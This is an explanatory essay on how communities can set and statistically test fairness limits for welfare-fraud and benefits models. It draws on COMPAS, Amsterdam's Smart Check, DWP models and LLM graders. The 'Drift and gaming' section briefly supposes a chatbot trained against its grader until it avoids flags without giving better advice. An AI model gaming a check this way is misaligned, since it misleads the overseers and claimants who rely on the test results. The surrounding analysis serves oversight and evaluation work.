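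Chouldechova studied COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether US defendants will reoffend. The news organization ProPublica had found that, among defendants who didn't reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to be rated high risk. The developer replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. In the data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so an equally reliable rating had to have unequal error rates.

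Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for models that give each person a probability. They considered three conditions: a score means the same thing in both groups, people who have the predicted trait get the same average score in both groups, and so do people who don't have it. A model can meet all three only if its predictions are perfect or the trait is equally common in both groups. Allowing small violations doesn't help much, because a model that nearly meets all three must be close to one of those two cases.

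One response is to relax a limit. Residents could accept a gap of 10 percentage points in the share of correct flags and 4 points in the false-positive rate. A model that flagged 1.3% of honest claims outside district A and still caught 80% of fraud would then pass, because 56% of its flags there would be correct. But honest people in district A would still be nearly four times as likely to be flagged as those elsewhere. Relaxing a limit determines who bears the mistakes, so residents should choose which one to relax after seeing figures like these.

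The agency could also change the system around the model by having caseworkers read every flagged file before sending a letter. Suppose they dismiss 90% of the wrong flags and none of the correct ones. Then 0.5% of honest claims would lead to a letter. About 95% of letters in district A and 77% elsewhere would be correct, so the gap would shrink from 39 points to 18.

The agency may also decide not to use the model. From April to August 2023, Amsterdam tested Smart Check, a model that helped staff decide which welfare applications to investigate. The city wanted less bias and better results than its existing checks produced. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes how the city abandoned the project. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that their result also applies to human decisions, so an agency that returns to manual checks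 still has to choose between the limits. But not using the model does satisfy people who object to software judging them at all.

### Who holds the power after a consultation

Critics object that consultation can make a system look legitimate while the people who translate the answers keep the power. The claimants may agree on 3%, but an engineer can still choose how to count honest claims, and officials can choose which models the claimants see. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023) describes participatory AI as largely unaccountable and without shared principles. In *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026), many people contribute parts of AI systems, but the researchers say they assembled and ran the systems themselves, without collective governance. People may also stop taking part. *The Right to AI* (2025) warns of "participation fatigue" when repeated consultations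 have no tangible results.

Amsterdam consulted a standing body, the Participation Council, about Smart Check. The council had up to 15 members, who were citizens and representatives of interest groups, according to the city's research site, openresearch.amsterdam. It could only give advice, and by 2024 it no longer existed.

The agency could limit the translators' power by publishing what people asked for, what it did about each request, who decided and why. Lee and colleagues note that public bodies often don't tell participants what effect their participation had. Their tool showed dispatchers how each group had ranked a charity, so staff could see when they were overriding the drivers. One driver trusted the nonprofit less after learning that its staff didn't share her priorities. Her reaction doesn't justify secrecy, because what she learned was true.

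A right to contest decisions helps people whom the model has wronged, and successful appeals reveal false flags that the agency had recorded as fraud. However, the Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* reports research in which a hypothetical right of appeal raised benefit recipients' trust in AI only slightly. An appeal against one decision also can't correct a wrong denominator, so claimants' groups need a way to challenge the formula itself.

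Standing representatives could follow the work after the consultation ends. The Federation of American Scientists' *A Decision Subject Representative Program for AI Systems* (2026) proposes them for systems that affect decisions about matters such as housing, jobs and bail. The program is modeled on an FDA program that recruits and trains patients to help oversee drugs, including helping to choose what a clinical trial measures. It would start with pilots at the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the US government, and at NIST, the standards agency. Starting with purchasing makes sense because an agency has more influence over a supplier before it signs the contract.

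Trained representatives are better at noticing a changed denominator than claimants who attend one meeting. But they may come to think like the officials they work with. An agency that appoints them can also choose agreeable ones, so claimants' groups could appoint them instead. Representatives also need more than a right to give advice. Bachmann and colleagues propose that people set binding thresholds before development starts, and that no one use the finished system until it meets them. If the agency accepts such a threshold in writing and the representatives receive the test results, it can't use a failing model without openly breaking the agreement.

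## Testing the limit against data

An agency that accepts a written limit must also agree on what counts as meeting it. Suppose the invented benefits agency promises that its model will flag honest claims in district A at a rate no more than 3 percentage points above the rate elsewhere. In the later year, the model flagged 45 of 900 honest claims in district A and 441 of 8,820 elsewhere. Both rates are 5%, so the observed gap is zero and the model seems to pass easily.

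But those counts partly reflect luck. In another year just like this one, the same model might flag 38 honest claims in district A, or 52. So the model passes a proper test only if the largest true gap that could plausibly have produced these counts, and not just the observed gap, is within 3 points.

### How the method changes the verdict

One way to calculate that largest gap is Hoeffding's inequality, which gives a margin of error that holds for any sample size and any true rate. If we allow a 2.5% chance of error for each of the two areas, or at most 5% in total, the margin for each area is:

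margin = √(ln(1/0.025) / (2n))

Here n is the number of honest claims. The margin is 4.5 points for district A and 1.4 points elsewhere, so the true rate could be as high as 9.5% in district A and as low as 3.6% elsewhere. The model fails because that gap is about 6 points. With the same rates and the same data from elsewhere, the agency would need about 7,640 honest claims from district A for the model to pass, which would take eight and a half years at 900 a year.

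The usual alternative to Hoeffding's margin is a normal approximation, which assumes that estimates from repeated samples would form a bell curve around the true gap. It also uses the observed rate of 5% to estimate how much results vary by chance. Hoeffding's margin has to be wide enough for rates near 50%, where results vary most.

upper limit = 0 + 1.645 × √(0.05 × 0.95 / 900 + 0.05 × 0.95 / 8,820)

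This comes to about 1.3 points, so the model passes. A third option, the exact binomial method, directly uses the probability of getting counts like 45 out of 900.

| Method | Largest plausible gap | Verdict | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 6.0 points | Fails | Claims are independent |
| Exact binomial | 2.1 points | Passes | Claims are independent, and each is either flagged or not |
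| Normal approximation | 1.3 points | Passes | Claims are independent, and there are enough flags for a bell curve |

The exact method seems best for simple counts like these, because it doesn't rely on the bell curve or need a margin as large as Hoeffding's. The Seldonian safety test can also use different methods. Thomas and colleagues mention Hoeffding's inequality and Student's t-test, which is closely related to the normal approximation. UMass Amherst's simple version uses the t-test.

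All three methods assume that the claims are independent, which is probably wrong here. As in the earlier example of repeated letters, the 900 honest claims may come from only 225 people, 11 of whom the model flags every quarter. If the same happens elsewhere, a normal approximation that counts people instead of claims gives an upper limit of about 2.5 points, so the model still passes, but narrowly.

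Residents don't need to follow the formulas, but before anyone sees the results, someone should tell them which method the agency will use and what it assumes. Otherwise, the agency could run all three tests and report one that passes. Residents should also know how often an acceptable model would fail. If the true gap were 2 points, which is within the limit, the normal test would fail the model about two-thirds of the time.

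### How many clean trials "never" requires

A test can't confirm that something never happens, but it can show that the rate is below some number. If the true rate is p, the chance of no violations in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the rule of three:

95% upper limit ≈ 3 / n

Three hundred clean trials therefore show that the rate is probably below 1%, while showing that it is probably below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean trials. The invented agency handled 9,600 honest claims in its first year, so it would need more than three years without a violation to reach that number. One violation would raise the requirement to about 47,000 trials. A model with a true rate of 1 in 20,000, half the limit, would have only a 22% chance of completing 30,000 trials without a violation.

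A chatbot can get through 30,000 simulated conversations much faster than 30,000 real ones. But 100 conversations reworded 300 times each are not 30,000 independent trials, because a chatbot that handles one version correctly will probably handle the others correctly too.

Someone also has to be able to recognize a violation. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) examines a chatbot that takes food and drink orders. The chatbot's automated quality gate flagged none of 100 conversations, so the rule of three would put the failure rate below about 3%, but people who read the same conversations confirmed 23 separate defects.

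### Tolerances smaller than the sampling error

The participants in the credit-rating study set average tolerances of 3.2% to 6% for the leading pairs of features and metrics. Luo and colleagues showed them results for 200 test applicants, 145 men and 55 women. The model gave a good rating to 124 of the men (86%) and 46 of the women (84%), a gap of about 2 points. The standard error of that gap, roughly the amount by which luck typically shifts it, is about 5.8 points, so the 95% margin of error is about 11 points either way. A test set this small can't show whether the gap between men and women among future applicants would be within 3 points, or even 6. With rates near 85%, an observed gap of zero would need about 770 men and 770 women to pass a 3-point limit.

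Some of the participants' choices would be even harder to test. They set an average tolerance of 3.2% for equalized odds between foreign workers and others. Only 37 of the 1,000 people in the full data are in the smaller group, so a test set of 200 would include about seven of them. Changing the prediction for one of those people would then change the group's rate by at least 14 percentage points.

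Counterfactual fairness is easier to test because it compares each applicant with an altered copy of the same record, so the test uses all 200 people. Even so, to pass a 5% limit at 95% confidence, the model can change its rating for at most 4 of the 200, although 10 changes would be exactly 5%. An organizer should work out such numbers before asking people to set tolerances, so that they can choose between a looser limit that the agency can check now and a stricter one that needs more data.

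### Small groups, missing labels and several limits

The invented claimants who wanted the model to flag at most 6% of honest claims in each language group later learned that one group had only 14 honest claims. Even if the model flagged none of the 14, the true rate could be as high as 19%. Showing that the rate is below 6% would take 49 honest claims with none flagged. The model would have to flag three of the 14 before chance became an unlikely explanation for exceeding the limit.

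Some groups are too small for any disparity to be statistically significant. Suppose a model turns down half of all applicants. If it turns down all four members of a group, chance alone would produce that result one time in 16, which is too often to count as significant at the usual 5% level. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) calculates this boundary for groups of different sizes. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) tested data with a planted 15-point gap and detected it in about 9% of runs when the group had 5 people and about 95% when it had 120.

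Groups quickly become small when they combine several traits. Five districts, two language groups, four age bands and two sexes make 80 combinations. The agency's 9,600 honest claims would average 120 per combination, and many combinations would have far fewer. The agency could pool similar groups, but that can hide the group the model treats worst.

*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* recommends classifying a group without a significant result as unresolved, not as fairly treated. If people suspect harm in a group too small to test, the paper suggests looking at other evidence, such as which features the model uses and how staff act on its results. An outsider could do this for the group of 14 by reading every flagged file.

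Often the agency doesn't know who belongs to which group. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has used a model to refer risky requests for advances to staff, who decide whether to pay. Advances are early payments to people who have just claimed Universal Credit, the country's main working-age benefit. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025) explains that the department analyzes a characteristic only if at least 70% of claimants have supplied it. Too few of the people the model referred had answered the optional equality questions, so DWP could test only one legally protected characteristic, age, and no combinations such as age and race. A low response rate can also bias the results, because people who distrust the department may be less likely to answer.

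In the available results, the model referred people aged 55 to 65 at 2.8 times the rate of those aged 35 to 44, and its referrals of the older group were only 0.58 times as likely to be correct. The older group was therefore more than 2.8 times as likely to face a check that ended with staff approving the payment. For people aged 66 and over, the referral rate was 49 times as high. DWP advises caution about that figure because the group made up only 0.1% of the data, which makes the estimate imprecise. The difference was still statistically significant, so equal treatment is an implausible explanation.

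Testing many groups means testing a separate limit for each. Six separate guarantees with δ = 5% each ensure only that all six hold with at least 70% probability, because their error probabilities can add up to 30%. Reducing each δ to 0.83% raises the joint guarantee to 95%, but makes each margin in the normal approximation about 45% wider.

The agency can skip this correction if it wants only a single verdict, such as releasing a model only if it passes all six tests on fresh data. A model that breaks one of the limits would still have to pass the test for that limit, which happens at most 5% of the time. However, good models fail more often under this rule. If a model has a 90% chance of passing each test, and the tests are independent, it has only a 53% chance of passing all six. The correction still matters if the agency publishes six separate findings or keeps submitting new models until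 one passes.

### Correcting for an imperfect grader

No agency can afford to have people read every chatbot conversation, so many developers use another language model as a grader. Suppose claimants allow the invented agency's chatbot to give wrong advice in at most 2% of conversations. A grader checks 10,000 conversations and flags 3%, which looks like a failure. But suppose it catches 90% of bad conversations (its sensitivity) and clears 98% of good ones (its specificity). A formula that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening corrects for both kinds of error:

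true rate = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

This gives 0.01 / 0.88, or about 1.1%. About 102 of the 300 flags are correct and about 198 are false alarms. The grader also misses about 11 bad conversations.

The corrected figure depends heavily on the specificity. If it were 97% instead of 98%, the estimated true rate would be zero, and if it were 99%, the estimate would be 2.2% and the chatbot would fail. The agency therefore has to measure the grader's errors by comparing its verdicts with human ones, and include the uncertainty from that comparison in the test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for this. If people check 100 bad and 500 good conversations, the upper limit on the true rate is about 2.2%, so the chatbot fails. If they check 2,000 good ones instead of 500, the upper limit falls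 to 1.8% and the chatbot passes.

But if people read 2,000 randomly chosen conversations and found wrong advice in 1.1% of them, the upper limit would be about 1.5%, without any grader. Lee and colleagues similarly tested seven graders on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote on which of two AI answers is better. Correcting the grader did not give a more precise result than using the same number of human judgments directly for any of the seven. On an easier benchmark, one grader did better than human judgments alone. When a violation is rare, graders may be more useful to an agency for finding cases for people to read than for estimating the rate.

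The correction also assumes that the grader's error rates stay the same. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two small models on biology questions and found that the graders were much better at judging one model's answers than the other's. Using the same correction for both models could lead to choosing the wrong model with high confidence. The agency should therefore recheck its grader whenever it changes the chatbot.

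Recent tests suggest that graders' mistakes depend on the subject and often go in one direction. *UDHRBench* (2026), a test of human-rights judgments, found that several graders missed violations more often than they wrongly flagged acceptable answers. In one setup, a model called Fanar missed about 20 violations for every false alarm. According to *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026), language models are generally poor at spotting unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance, but better with explicit harm such as violence. Advice about benefits seems closer to finance than to violence.

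A grader can be accurate overall and still be too error-prone to test a particular limit. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 judged whether points from different reviews of a scientific paper were similar, with a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 97%. A grader with the same error rates would wrongly flag about 3% of good conversations, so the agency could hardly tell from a 3% flag rate whether the true rate was zero or 1%.

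The correction can't help when the grader flags nothing, as with the food-ordering chatbot. Zhang and colleagues found that its grader often detected problems but had no suitable category for them. It scored only intent, brand voice and personalization, so it usually recorded mistakes in the ordering process under "brand voice". The gate didn't use those scores and failed a conversation only for technical reasons, such as no reply. This is one company's account of its own product, but an agency can easily check for the same fault by planting a few bad conversations and seeing whether the system reports them.

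### Drift and gaming

A model that passes before release can fail later because the cases change. Amsterdam's Smart Check, the welfare model the city abandoned in 2023, is an example. An early version wrongly flagged people with non-Western nationalities almost twice as often as people with Western ones. The city largely removed that gap by reweighting the training data, and before the live pilot it stated that the model treated groups more equally than existing practice did on almost all sensitive characteristics.

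The bias reversed in the pilot. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* reports that the model became more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. The cause is unclear. The training data may have contributed, because more than half of its cases merited investigation, while the city's staff normally flagged only about 7% of recipients. The pilot also covered only a few months of applications, so chance may explain some of the change.

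Frequent retesting catches drift sooner but leaves less data for each test. The invented agency gets about 225 honest claims a quarter from district A. With a normal approximation and δ = 5%, an observed gap of zero would have an upper limit of 2.5 points. Dividing the 5% among four quarterly tests, to keep the year's total risk at 5%, would raise the upper limit to 3.4 points, and the model would fail even with no observed gap. It might be better to run a formal test once a year and, between tests, ask a reviewer to look at the files on much weaker evidence of a gap.

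The agency also needs to keep checking some claims the model doesn't flag, or it will never learn how much fraud the model misses. DWP sends staff a random sample of low-risk requests mixed with high-risk ones, without telling them which is which.

Pressure to meet a limit can also change what the number measures. Amsterdam chose to equalize the share of each group that the model wrongly flagged. Lighthouse Reports found that when the city narrowed the gap in this share between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants, the gap in how often flags were wrong grew, and so did the gap between full-time parents and other people. This can happen without anyone cheating, but the invented agency could also meet its limit by renaming its fraud letters "requests for information", or by training a chatbot against the grader until the chatbot learned to avoid flags without giving better advice.

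Whether a limit applies to a process can depend on what the process is called. In October 2026 a British member of parliament asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation, and how the results differed by protected characteristic. The reply, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), gave no figures and stated that the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) doesn't use AI to refer claims directly for fraud investigation. A month later, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported that the department was testing a model that picks claims for review, with staff making all the decisions. Both statements can be true, but a limit on "fraud investigations" might not cover those reviews. Claimants can help prevent this gap by defining the event by what happens to them, such as having to send in bank statements. They can also track figures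 that the agency has no target for, such as successful appeals.

### What to do when there is not enough data

A test can show that a model meets a limit, show that it breaks the limit, or be inconclusive. With Hoeffding's margins, the true gap between district A and elsewhere could be up to 6 points in either direction, so the test is inconclusive for the 3-point limit. Someone has to decide in advance what happens after an inconclusive test, and that decision determines who has the burden of proof.

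| Rule while the question is open | Who has to produce evidence | Who bears the cost of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Don't use the model until it passes | The agency | Claimants who would have been paid sooner, and taxpayers if the model would have caught more fraud |
| Use the model until someone shows that it breaks the limit | Claimants | Honest people whom the model wrongly flags |
| Use it on a small scale, and stop on a fixed date unless it has passed | The agency, by that date | People in the trial |

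DWP's assessment came closest to a rule of using the model until someone proves harm. The department reported minimal concern about discrimination and kept the model running, with plans to retrain it. It argued that a person makes every decision, that a referral typically delays an approved payment by one day, and that the model finds fraud about three times as well as random checks. These reasons are relevant, but none shows how the model treats people of different races. Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?* reports Amnesty International's objection that the department may have built systems that are "untestable for discrimination" and then used this limitation as an excuse.

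Making the agency prove compliance gives it a reason to collect the missing data. Claimants can't collect it because they don't have the records or the power to run a trial. But the agency's caseworkers never had to pass such a test. If they flag more honest people than the model does, waiting for proof keeps the worse system in place and harms the people the limit was meant to protect. The agency should therefore test the hand checks with the same method and δ. Claimants may have good reasons not to tell a fraud department their ethnicity, so an independent body could hold that information and report only totals.

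The small trial seems fairest for district A. Caseworkers could read every flagged file before any letter went out, while the agency collected more honest claims and published the upper limit each quarter. If the model hadn't passed by the agreed date, the agency would stop using it. The group of 14 would never have enough claims for a statistical test, so waiting for one would mean either banning the model forever or ignoring that group. For this group, the agency could promise that an outsider will review every flag, and let its members decide whether that is good enough.
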